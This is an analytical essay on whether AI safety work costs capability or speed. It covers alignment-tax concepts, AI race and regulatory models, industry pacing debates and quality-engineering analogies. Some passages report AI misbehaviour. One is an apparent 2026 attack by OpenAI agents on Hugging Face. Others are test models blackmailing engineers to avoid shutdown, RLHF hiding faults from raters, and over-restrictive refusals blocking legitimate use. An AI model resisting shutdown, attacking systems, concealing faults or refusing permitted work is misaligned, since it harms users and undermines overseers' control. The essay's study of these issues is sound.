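# Do safety and performance trade off in AI systems? The arguments and the evidence

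## What the dispute is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is research and engineering that aims to keep AI systems from causing harm or acting without authority. It takes researchers' time, computing power and money, and some of it stops systems from doing what users ask. People who build, study and regulate AI have long argued about whether the systems, and the companies behind them, get less done as a result.

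Two slogans dominate the argument. One is that safety slows AI down. The other is that safety and speed are compatible, because customers leave products they cannot trust and unsupervised systems fail in costly and unpredictable ways. Prominent people in the industry repeated both in September 2026, and much of the time they did not contradict each other.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) turned the first slogan into a demand. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, wants the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He wants companies to continue training models but take long enough to align each one (to train it to pursue what its developers and users intend) and protect it against misuse, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly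 reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His argument is about the industry's pace and does not imply that a safe model is worse than an unsafe one. The same essay describes Anthropic's aim as showing that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, which is close to the other slogan.

Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke after Amodei at a conference that month and made the opposite case. He said that having to choose between innovation, speed and safe products is "a false choice" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Yet TechRadar's *'We're going through a new industrial revolution'* quotes him telling companies to "take a pause and make sure you get it right" if a product is not going to be safe. Huang therefore accepts that safety can delay a product, but he denies that the industry needs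 new laws or a common slowdown.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a similar argument the same day. He said companies have a commercial reason to align their models because nobody will want an agent (an AI model that works through many steps with tools and chooses each step itself) that does not do what they ask. His example was Meta's Muse, which the company held back for several months to work on safety and security, according to Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*. Meta may well gain enough trust to make up for the delay, but the work still took time, and Zuckerberg reported this while arguing that companies already have the right incentives. His reasoning about customers also leaves out harms to people other than those who made the decision, which economists call externalities. These affect a company mainly through legal liability, which Zuckerberg also mentions.

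Huang used the second slogan to argue against more rules, but Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) use it to argue for more safety work. In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, they describe investment in safety and security as a way to enable innovation in emerging economies.

### Three places where a trade-off could exist

A trade-off between safety and performance could exist in the trained model, in the deployed system, or in the company or industry.

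The trained model is the network as it leaves training. One question is whether safety training, such as teaching it to refuse dangerous requests, makes it worse at tasks such as mathematics or programming. The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the capability a model loses when its developers train it to reach a stated level of safety. The deployed system is the model together with its safeguards, meaning anything a developer adds to prevent harm in use, such as a filter, a refusal rule, monitoring or a limit on who gets access. A filter can block a chemistry teacher's question even when the model has kept all of its ability. For a company or an industry, safety work may make a product more expensive to develop, delay its release and delay the next product.

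Many writers use "tax" more loosely. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, counts developers' time and extra computing power along with lost performance. Its two extremes are "No Tax", where developers lose no performance by aligning a system and have no reason to deploy an unaligned one, and "Max Tax", where they lose all performance.

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, describes three burdens that aligning a model can impose. The performance tax is the capability a model loses by being aligned. Leike proposes measuring it as the percentage of extra computation the aligned model needs at the time of use to match the unaligned model's score. If the developer must always generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. The development tax is the research time, computation and human feedback that alignment takes. The time-to-deployment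 tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned enough to release. Leike estimated that this took about nine months for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and later fell to about three months, once the team could reuse its data and code.

Leike's performance tax covers both the model and the system around it. One of his examples is DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator whose conservative safety measures made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes, while rivals with fewer such measures attracted more users. He adds that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways. To the extent that the tax came from limits on what users could request, testing the model alone would have missed it.

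A single technique can also do well on one measure and badly on another. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* rates proposals for safe AI separately on performance, cost and date. It rates value learning, which means training the most advanced AIs available to have human values, as very competitive on performance and pretty competitive on cost. Value learning does badly on date because it is probably harder to get right than the alternatives and so takes longer.

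Competitive pressure most directly affects the industry's pace. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of more than $7 trillion in spending on AI over the next five years, which the leading developers can turn into profit only by outpacing their rivals. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now directs the AI Futures Project, told Mills that he does not believe anyone can scale AI safely. He wants the top companies to stop using their vast computing power to improve models, which would force a slowdown. Even if all of this is right, safety training might not change a given model's test scores.

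### What counts as safety and what as performance

A system is safe if harmful or unauthorised outcomes from its use are rare and minor. Performance is what a system or its developer gets done. It can mean task success, output per hour or speed of development, so a claim about performance is unclear without a stated measure.

A broad enough definition of "performance" can settle the dispute by itself. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long safety plan from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) remark in a footnote that safety is itself an aspect of performance, since nobody wants an unsafe agent. That is reasonable in ordinary speech, but it makes every gain in safety a gain in performance by definition, so anyone can describe a slower, safer system as a better-performing one. Shah and colleagues avoid this by using the word for something narrower that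 trades off against safety, such as cost, speed or reasoning ability.

Zuckerberg comes closer to settling the dispute by definition. In Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown*, he responds to the proposal that companies slow down capabilities until alignment catches up by saying that trust and alignment are themselves becoming "the most important capabilities". If alignment is a capability, the proposal hardly makes sense. He may be right that customers will pay for alignment, and sales figures could help test that, but calling it a capability adds no evidence about whether safety and performance trade off.

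Some claims about the trade-off depend on how people define or measure safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes companies that present advances in capability as progress in safety by reporting safety scores that rise with general ability anyway. Others use "safety" to mean going slowly, which makes a trade-off with performance true by definition.

### Moving along the curve and moving up to it

With a given model, staff and budget, a developer can achieve various combinations of safety and performance. The best of these form the trade-off curve, which engineers and economists also call the Pareto frontier. A developer on the curve can get more of one only by giving up some of the other, while a developer below it can improve both by using the same resources better.

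Such curves are common in engineering. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a simple linear controller, which performs less well on average if its designer makes it robust to the worst disturbances. According to the paper, engineers poorly understand the trade-offs for systems built on language models.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) builds a trade-off into an economic model. A company has a quantity X of one input, such as computing power, and divides it into X_s for safety and X_p for performance. With constant elasticities, and leaving out scale factors, performance p and safety s are then

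p = X_p^β  and  s = X_s^α · p^(−θ)

The exponents α and β set how strongly safety and performance respond to computing power. The exponent θ sets how much harder safety becomes as performance grows. If θ is 0.5, a system that performs 10% better is about 5% less safe unless the company also devotes more computing power to safety. Even if θ is zero, the company faces a tradeoff, because computing power used for safety cannot be used for performance. If θ is above zero, better performance also increases the computing power needed for each unit of safety. The model assumes these relationships, so it isn't evidence that they hold in real systems. It also assumes that the company wastes no computing power.

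The two slogans can both be true because real organisations waste resources. Suppose two hypothetical teams use the same agent to answer customers' requests and have the same number of human reviewers. Team A sends its riskiest requests to the reviewers. It handles 100 requests an hour, with 4 harmful outcomes per 1,000. To halve the harm, it sends more requests to review, the queue grows, and output falls to 90 an hour. Team B's reviewers check requests in order of arrival, so they spend most of the day on harmless ones. Bad answers reach customers, who come back, and the agent does the work again. Team B then adopts Team A's stricter routine.

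| | Before | After | Output | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 100 an hour, 4 harmful per 1,000 | 90 an hour, 2 harmful per 1,000 | −10% | −50% |
| Team B | 80 an hour, 6 harmful per 1,000 | 90 an hour, 2 harmful per 1,000 | +12.5% | −67% |

Team A moved along the curve, while Team B started below it and moved up to it. They ended with the same routine and the same results, but Team A can honestly report that improving safety reduced its output by a tenth, and Team B that it raised output by an eighth. A survey of many teams like B would show safety and output improving together, but it would not show how much output a team already on the curve has to give up for more safety. Team B is now on the curve, so it too would have to give up output to get down to 1 harmful outcome per 1,000.

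Better methods can also push the curve outwards. If a new review tool let both teams handle 100 requests an hour with 2 harmful outcomes per 1,000, the old trade-off between speed and harm would no longer apply. Shah and colleagues recommend this approach, usually by making a safe design perform better. Occasionally, one design improves both safety and performance. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer perform better, and overseers can inspect the written reasoning. Other designs still reduce performance. An agent that picks at random among its best few options, instead of always taking the top one, should be less likely to exploit loopholes in its instructions. But it also plans worse in general, and Shah and colleagues do not expect the safety benefit to justify the loss in performance.

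A whole industry can have room to improve both safety and performance. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose AI, a specialist firm that adapts it, and a regulator that sets minimum safety standards. When the regulator holds both firms to suitable standards, safety and performance are both higher than with no regulation, or with regulation of only one firm, because the rules act as a commitment. This result is theoretical and depends on the model's assumptions about incentives, but it shows that a binding rule need not reduce performance.

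### The claim that unsupervised systems degrade unpredictably

People who hold that safety makes up for any performance it sacrifices often argue that AI systems degrade unpredictably when left unsupervised. This argument makes three claims that need separate tests: that the systems lack a check, that they get worse as they run longer or grow larger, and that nobody can forecast the decline.

"Unsupervised" here means that no person or independent check reviews the system's actions with the power to stop or correct them. The term is unrelated to "unsupervised learning", which means training models on unlabelled data. Degradation is a fall in average performance or safety, or a rise in the spread of outcomes, as a system runs longer or grows larger. It can happen through drift, in which the system's behaviour gradually moves away from its instructions or from how it first behaved.

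*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warned that AI systems "fail in unexpected and unpredictable ways". It uses the term "failure of assurance" for cases where operators cannot adequately monitor or control a system while it runs. Its invented scenarios show that some of the three claims can hold when others don't. In one, a phone app for spotting skin cancer misses it in Black users for several years before public health researchers notice. Nobody was checking the app's results, but the app had not got worse over time. The fault was there from the first day because the developers had trained and tested the app mainly on data from northern Europe, and a trial on more varied patients would have exposed it. In another, software that runs power plants for profit strains the turbines past their physical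 limits during a heat wave, and dozens fail in the fifth week. This damage builds up with running time, but an engineer who knew the limits could have predicted it. The brief predates today's language-model agents and relies on scenarios, so it is more useful as an illustration of the claim than as evidence for it.

"Getting worse" can also mean either a lower average or a wider spread of results. An agent might complete 90 of 100 tasks correctly in its first hour and 70 in its tenth. If it does so in every run, its average has fallen but its behaviour is entirely predictable, and the operator can restart it every few hours. Another agent might still average 90 in its tenth hour, but with some runs reaching 99 and others only 60. That wider spread matters a great deal to a hospital or a bank that has to withstand the worst results. Even a wide spread can be predictable overall, as house fires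 are to an insurer, who cannot tell which houses will burn but knows roughly how many.

Whether a forecast fails depends on the forecaster as much as on the system. Suppose the engineers predict that nine runs in ten will end with between 65 and 75 correct tasks in the tenth hour, and half the runs fall outside that range. The forecast has failed, even if all of those runs scored above 75.

These findings need different data. A few runs, measured early and late, can reveal a large fall in the average, but detecting a wider spread takes many runs under the same conditions. A single major failure, such as the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, which Amodei gives as a reason for slowing down, shows that such failures can happen but doesn't establish the average or the spread. Researchers can show that a forecast failed only if someone wrote it down beforehand. To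 attribute any of these results to the lack of supervision, they also need to run the same system with a check for comparison.

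## The case that safety costs speed

Every leading AI company has limited chips, researchers and time, and whatever it uses for safety it cannot use to make its next model more capable. A rival that skips the safety work can put those resources into capability and get there first. If being first brings most of the profit or power, the careful company loses its market and much of its say in how the technology develops. On this view, competition limits each company to as much safety work as its rivals are willing to do.

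The trade-off is easiest to see in computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes Anthropic's registration statement, which calls the company's computing power "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. The company also says in the filing that demand has historically exceeded capacity, so safety experiments compete with other uses for computing time. According to figures Gan cites, safety used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in one week of 2026. Others have promised or asked for much more. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI, and a group of prominent researchers called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

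Shantanu Jain, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said that, by default, companies and countries each gain from pushing "the accelerator all the way down", even if a slower arrival of AI would be better for humanity (The Indian Express, *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*).

### A race in which safety subtracts from speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model of this reasoning. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Only the winner finishes its AI, so only its precautions affect the outcome. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

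A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors think this is close to real AI research, where organisations know their resources but not how hard the problem is. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of letting an equally careful rival win is worth s·e. Against that, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, where n is the number of teams, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at

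s = µ / (e·n)

whenever µ is smaller than e·n. If µ is at least that large, every team chooses total safety.

If two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 both start at total safety, each wins half the time and always avoids disaster when it wins, so its expected payoff is 0.5. If Team A cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%, and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. Team B has the same reason to cut, and both teams have reason to keep cutting until they reach 0.5. If A then draws a capability of 0.8 and B draws 0.6, A wins with a score of 0.3 to 0.1 and has an even chance of causing a disaster. Across all draws, each team still wins half the time, as it did when both were fully safe, but its expected payoff has halved to 0.25.

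Small changes to the setting move the answer a long way:

| Teams | Maximum capability µ | Enmity e | Safety each team chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

Disaster becomes more likely when both teams in the example can see both capabilities, because the stronger team then keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. The capabilities are random draws between 0 and 1, which lie a third apart on average, so average safety falls to a third and the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds. This is a problem for anyone who wants AI companies to publish more about their progress. Armstrong and colleagues concede, however, that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust one another enough to reach an agreement.

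The trade-off enters the model through the minus sign in c − s. Each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, from the first sensible precaution to the last excessive one. The paper offers no data for this. A reader in *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that teams may need some safety to be effective in the real world at all. If so, increasing s would raise a team's score up to some point and lower it only beyond that, and a team racing to win would go at least that far without any regulator pushing it. The maximum µ, which measures how far skill outweighs risk-taking, matters just as much, and nobody has measured it for AI.

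### How much delay a limit on danger requires

The race model does not include time or customers. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, adds both in two papers dated November 2026, in which a regulator sets the rules for one leading laboratory. Gan discloses that Anthropic's Claude derived and checked the algebra and wrote the simulation code under his direction, and that he checked the output. The laboratory starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outdoes top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Its computing power doubles every six months. In the reference case, the laboratory uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. It finishes in 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control.

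The 18 months and the 75% are judgments by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. Many people would put the danger far lower, and Gan mentions surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. He argues that a lower estimate doesn't change his main bounds, because the limit he sets on danger scales down with the danger.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can guarantee both a risk ceiling and a development deadline. The risk ceiling caps the chance of catastrophe in any month, at about 1.6% for each of three companies in the worked scenario. The development deadline requires every capability to arrive no more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. This deadline represents pressure from a competitor, since the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

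Whether both promises can hold depends on how much protection a month of safety research buys. Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock that reduces the danger of every later model. Without any, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the laboratory has to halve the danger nearly six times. With every chip on safety research and the productivity that Gan takes as his reference, one halving takes 2.9 months. The shortest possible time to comply is therefore

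T = ln(57) / (0.236 × a) ≈ 17.2 / a months

where 0.236 is the fastest monthly growth of safety knowledge at the reference productivity and a is the true productivity as a fraction of it. The laboratory has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 that the deadline allows. If a is below 0.57, it needs more than 30 months, and no schedule can keep both promises.

That calculation is generous, because it leaves no computing power for building the final model. Gan therefore tests a schedule that a laboratory could follow, called learn-then-replay. For the first 12 months, all computing power goes to safety research and capability does not advance. By then the laboratory has four times the computing power it started with, so it can repeat its original development path with 12.5% of the total instead of 50%. It reaches every milestone a year late and gives the remaining 87.5% to safety. This works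 if a is at least 0.69, about a fifth above 0.57, the minimum that any schedule needs. Gan cannot say whether another schedule would work if a is between 0.57 and 0.69.

At a productivity of 0.69, learn-then-replay cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. But customers get no service until month 30 and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. The model doesn't cover how a company would survive two and a half years without customers. If the regulator can rule out any productivity below the reference level, seven and a half months of learning is enough. The five-year loss is then 4.1%, though customers still lose about half the value of the first two years.

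In this model, slowing down reduces risk only if the laboratory can use the extra time to make its systems safer. A dangerous system adds risk every month it runs, so a slower laboratory faces that risk for longer at each level of capability. One proposed rule would limit capability research to 7.7% of computing power and guarantee 25% to safety research. If safety research were useless, that rule would delay the final model by a year and raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

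Nobody knows the true productivity, and the reference value is not an estimate of it. Gan derived the value from another AI Futures Project judgment, that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, by treating that regime as a 12-month pause.

### Who gives up the computing power

The computing power for extra safety research can come from customers instead of capability research. The other paper, on allocating computing power, compares the two options and limits customers' losses to 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months. If customers give up the computing power, safety's share can rise from 5% to 14.8%, every capability still arrives on its original date, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. Concentrating the safety work early lowers it to 51%, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows. In this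 scenario, safety reduces performance, in the sense of service to users, without slowing development.

Whether customers or capability research should give up computing power depends partly on whether customers can use capability research's chips once the final model is ready. If they can, every month of delay harms them a lot, and they do better to give up some service now. If those chips can't easily serve customers, delay harms them less, and capability research should give up some computing power too. The answer also depends on how much computing power research already uses. Gan calculates that research should give some up in either case once its share exceeds 64%. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers, although that figure includes free users and internal use.

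The same paper quantifies this section's opening argument. Moving one percentage point of computing power out of capability research delays the final model by 0.11 months. A laboratory that abandoned safety research and gave its 5% to capability would finish about half a month sooner over 18 months. Even halving capability research's share of computing power delays the final model by only 4.1 months, because the paper assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power and that the supply of chips keeps growing. Half a month could decide a close race, but it is weak support for the claim that no laboratory can spare resources for safety.

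Everything so far assumes that safety research does nothing for capability. Gan relaxes this assumption by trying 13 versions of how safety research might work, including three in which it also speeds up development. In those three, a given amount of safety work causes less delay and smaller losses for customers, so a regulator who knew this would require more of it. A regulator who had to fix the shares in advance, without knowing, could leave the probability of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary. In the ten versions without this side benefit, not knowing adds at most 0.15 points under the same cap on customers' losses. So a regulator who wrongly believes in a strict trade-off requires too little safety work, and learning whether safety work helps capability matters more here than learning whether safety research is weak.

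### A premise that opponents share

People who disagree about whether to slow AI development mostly agree that anyone who slows down alone will lose ground. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier (2026)*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to control the pace of automated AI research. Its central claim is that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, more than 1,200 people signed, including Amodei, several of his co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist.

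The letter does not ask anyone to slow down now. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi, a blogger who supports the letter, says he thinks this is why so many people could sign it. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis, even though he considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter in statements to CNN. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, as saying that the industry may have to pace development so that society has time to "harden".

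Amodei went further in September and called for slower progress. When others proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. In Gan's model, slowing down is worthwhile only if research can use the extra time, and Amodei now believes that it can. He also claims that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice commercial advantage or the US lead. This fits the race model, where two teams at total safety win exactly as often as two teams at half safety, so teams that coordinate don't lose position. A slowdown would still delay the benefits he expects from AI, such as cures for major diseases.

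In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports limits on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

President Donald Trump has the same fear but refused the slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's newsletter commentary *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Alberto also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Both reactions make sense only if slowing down is a disadvantage. Washington has been more willing to accept measures that don't slow development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) credits the White House with a hotline to China for reporting incidents and an accord that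 encourages companies to admit outside evaluators.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the AI Futures Project that the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. But even he would resume development if China then seemed determined to race regardless, going as slowly as possible without losing.

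### What competition does to a careful company

Anthropic is the natural test of whether a company can bear the losses alone. Amodei says that it has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He also says that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better practices, because recruits and customers ask for them, but that its lead also makes the whole field move faster. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely.

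Critics doubt that the promise would hold under pressure. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company, but says that at other times it does not. He finds no explanation of how Amodei would discover that safe development had become impossible, or why Amodei would then stop. He thinks Anthropic's race to the front encourages everyone else to race. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, himself says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

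The steps Anthropic has taken alone are small. It will try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to develop the next one, while the law Amodei proposes would require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the longer wait would delay it by about two months. By the same modelling, postponing one model's initial training by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. Even so, a pause can set a company back by much less time than it lasts.

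### Whether models that assume a trade-off can support one

Sceptics can fairly reply that the argument is circular. *Racing to the Precipice* subtracts safety from speed in its scoring rule, then finds that racing teams neglect safety. The model therefore cannot show that safety slows teams down, and its results about enmity and the number of teams hold only if the scoring rule is accurate.

Gan's starting point is harder to reject, because his shares of computing power have to add up to 100%. But a company can still gain safety without losing speed, like Team B in the earlier example. A safety test may reveal a fault that would have ruined a month of training, or it may run on a chip that bad planning would otherwise have left idle.

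The models are more useful for showing how large the cost would be if it exists, and when it would matter. In the race model, the cost stops affecting the result once skill counts for enough or the teams dislike each other less. In Gan's model, it can fall entirely on customers. Gan's scenario and Lifland's estimates don't independently confirm each other, because both rest on judgments from the AI Futures Project, which campaigns for slower development.

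More than a thousand employees and several chief executives in the industry say that competition discourages caution. They are well placed to know the pressures on their companies, but they also have an interest in saying so. A company that doesn't want to wait can use its rivals as an excuse, and Alberto lists marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market flotation as one reading of Amodei's essay. At most, their agreement shows that people in the industry believe in the trade-off.

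That belief can do damage even if it is false. Teams in the race model decide how many precautions to take based on how much they think precautions will slow them down. Two teams that wrongly expect a slowdown will therefore cut precautions just as far as two teams that are right, and will take on the risk without gaining any speed.

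## The case that safety pays for itself

People who hold that safety pays for itself think this mistake is common. They say safety work can make a model more useful, cut the cost of producing it, attract customers who would otherwise hold back, and let engineers release changes faster. These benefits arise in different ways and from different kinds of safety, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

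### A model that does what people ask

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 LessWrong essay, argues that a negative tax would be better than "No Tax," the supposed best case. Under a negative tax, alignment makes a model more capable than its unaligned counterpart, so even a company that cared only about winning would align its models.

The essay's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they prefer. The essay calls GPT-4 far more useful and far more aligned than the same model before this training, and quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper that reported a similar gain in large models. All the leading companies adopted RLHF, probably because they could not compete without it.

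Commenters on the essay pointed out that raters in RLHF reward answers both for being helpful and for being harmless. One of them expected a model to become even more capable if raters rewarded only helpfulness, because it would stop refusing requests. If so, the spread of RLHF shows that the combined training is worthwhile, but not that the harmlessness part is. The response in the thread was that GPT-4 differs from the model before RLHF in far more than refusals, which is true but doesn't show that the refusals are worthwhile.

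Another commenter objected to the term, arguing that if nine in ten alignment methods paid for themselves, every company would use those nine, and the "tax" would be the cost of the tenth. Even a method that improves a model has a cost if the same money would have bought a bigger improvement elsewhere. *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* (Rosenblatt, 2025) lists papers to support the view that safety and usefulness can rise together. But AE Studio's own summary describes one of them as a way to lose less capability during RLHF, which reduces the tax but doesn't make it negative.

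The more serious disagreement is about what RLHF achieves. It trains a model to avoid actions that people can recognise as bad, so a model with a fault that raters can't see would still get good ratings. One commenter concluded that this makes matters worse by hiding failures. The response was that without such training, today's models would explain to anyone how to make anthrax. Both can be right, since RLHF can prevent misuse now and still be a poor guide to how a more powerful model will behave. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that even among people who expect systems based on language models to become powerful enough for a coup, most would not trust those systems just because RLHF makes today's models docile.

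This argument does support obedience to the user. People get more done with a model that follows instructions, and they don't want one that insults them or makes things up. But a customer who wants help with a weapon finds a model less useful if it refuses. The essay concedes that such trade-offs remain and claims only that some techniques allow more safety at any given level of performance.

### Building quality in

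Manufacturers had a version of this dispute long before AI developers did. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician, told Japanese executives after the Second World War that better quality would lower their costs. Companies usually tried to improve quality by inspecting finished goods and scrapping or repairing the bad ones, so they paid to make each defect, find it and fix it. Deming wanted them to correct the process that produced the defects instead.

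Deming's tool was the control chart, a running plot of measurements that helps a factory tell ordinary variation from a new fault. In *Statistical Techniques and International Trade*, an address to executives in Tokyo, Deming (1953) described a cotton mill where three quarters of the women who had been repairing faulty work a year earlier had moved into production. The mill made more, with better quality and no new machines. He also promised "decreased inspection, but with increased assurance" of quality. He expected the gains from a stronger market position to be even larger, though harder to measure. His examples came from companies that were applying his methods, several of them at a convention for an award in his name, so they show what was possible but not how often it happened.

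Philip Crosby, who ran quality control at the conglomerate ITT, put the argument in terms of the cost of mistakes. In Crosby's *The Cost of Transactions*, cleaning a hotel room costs $3. If the laundry has run out of towels, someone has to bring them later, which adds at least $1. Crosby calls this a 25% increase, but it is about 33%. According to UEN Pressbooks' *Philip Crosby*, he estimated that doing things wrong could cost a company 20 to 25% of its revenue.

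The hotel example leaves out the price of prevention. If towels are missing from 30 rooms a day, the return trips cost $30 a day, and fixing the laundry saves money only if it costs less than that. Crosby thought it almost always would cost less. Quality Digest quotes him as saying that doing things right the first time "adds nothing to the cost", and he wanted companies to aim for zero defects. Deming did not share that goal. He warned in Tokyo that extreme uniformity may be costly in some products, and *Statistical Control of Quality in Japan* (1969) calls it a great mistake to set a goal that is "unattainable or too costly to attain". Deming's factories, like Team B in the earlier example, had waste to remove. He did not claim that a factory without waste could keep improving quality at no cost.

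He didn't want to abolish inspection either. His rule, as Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, sets it out, is to inspect every item if

p > cost of inspecting one item / cost of letting one defect through

where p is the share of items that are defective, and otherwise to inspect none. If an inspection costs $1 and a missed defect costs $500, a factory should inspect everything until fewer than 1 item in 500 is defective. If a missed defect costs $50 million, the threshold is 1 in 50 million. So for rare catastrophes, the rule of the man who told companies to stop depending on inspection calls for checking everything. It also assumes that an inspector always spots a defect, and nobody can promise that for an AI model. Even in ordinary manufacturing, Papadakis, an industrial inspection specialist, found several cases where full inspection remained necessary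 indefinitely.

*You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System*, a community post on the European Commission's Futurium website, applies Deming's argument to AI. It classes most current safety work as inspection, including filters, evaluations and red-teaming (in which testers try to make a model misbehave), because these methods catch bad behaviour after training has produced it. The post recommends stabilising the model's internal workings instead, using a method that the writer's own team is developing, but it gives no results. It also counts RLHF as inspection, so its criticism extends to the LessWrong essay's best example of safety work that improves performance.

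*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) argues for building alignment into training from the start. Developers now align a model after it has acquired its main capabilities, which, according to the paper, leaves it easy to misalign. The paper's case is that alignment built in early would last better, but for Deming's argument to apply, it would also have to cost less than alignment added later.

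AI developers may not yet be able to follow Deming's advice to build quality in. Baudin (2012), in *Deming's Point 3 of 14*, notes that Deming made an exception for products such as computer chips, where nobody knew how to do this and makers had to sort good from bad. Baudin writes in *Quality and Me (Part I)* that market pressure led chipmakers to begin mass production when only 10% of their chips worked. Language models resemble chips in this respect, because no known training method reliably produces an aligned one.

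Inspection can still improve the process if a developer acts on the results. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes tests in which models blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic then changed its safety training. This resembles Deming's approach, but it doesn't show that the change saved money.

The manufacturing argument works for faults that cost the maker money through returns, repairs or lost customers. Crosby defined quality as conformance to requirements, and a developer could make refusing dangerous requests one of its requirements. But when a model wrongly helps someone build a weapon, the harm falls on the victims, while the customer is satisfied and has no reason to complain or leave.

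### Customers delegate more to systems they trust

AE Studio, an alignment research company, is presenting the market argument to officials in Congress, the White House and defence agencies. It tells them that alignment makes AI "reliable under pressure", so a country can trust aligned AI with more important work. AE Studio has an interest in persuading them, but the mechanism is plausible, and Zuckerberg relies on it too when he says nobody will want a disobedient agent.

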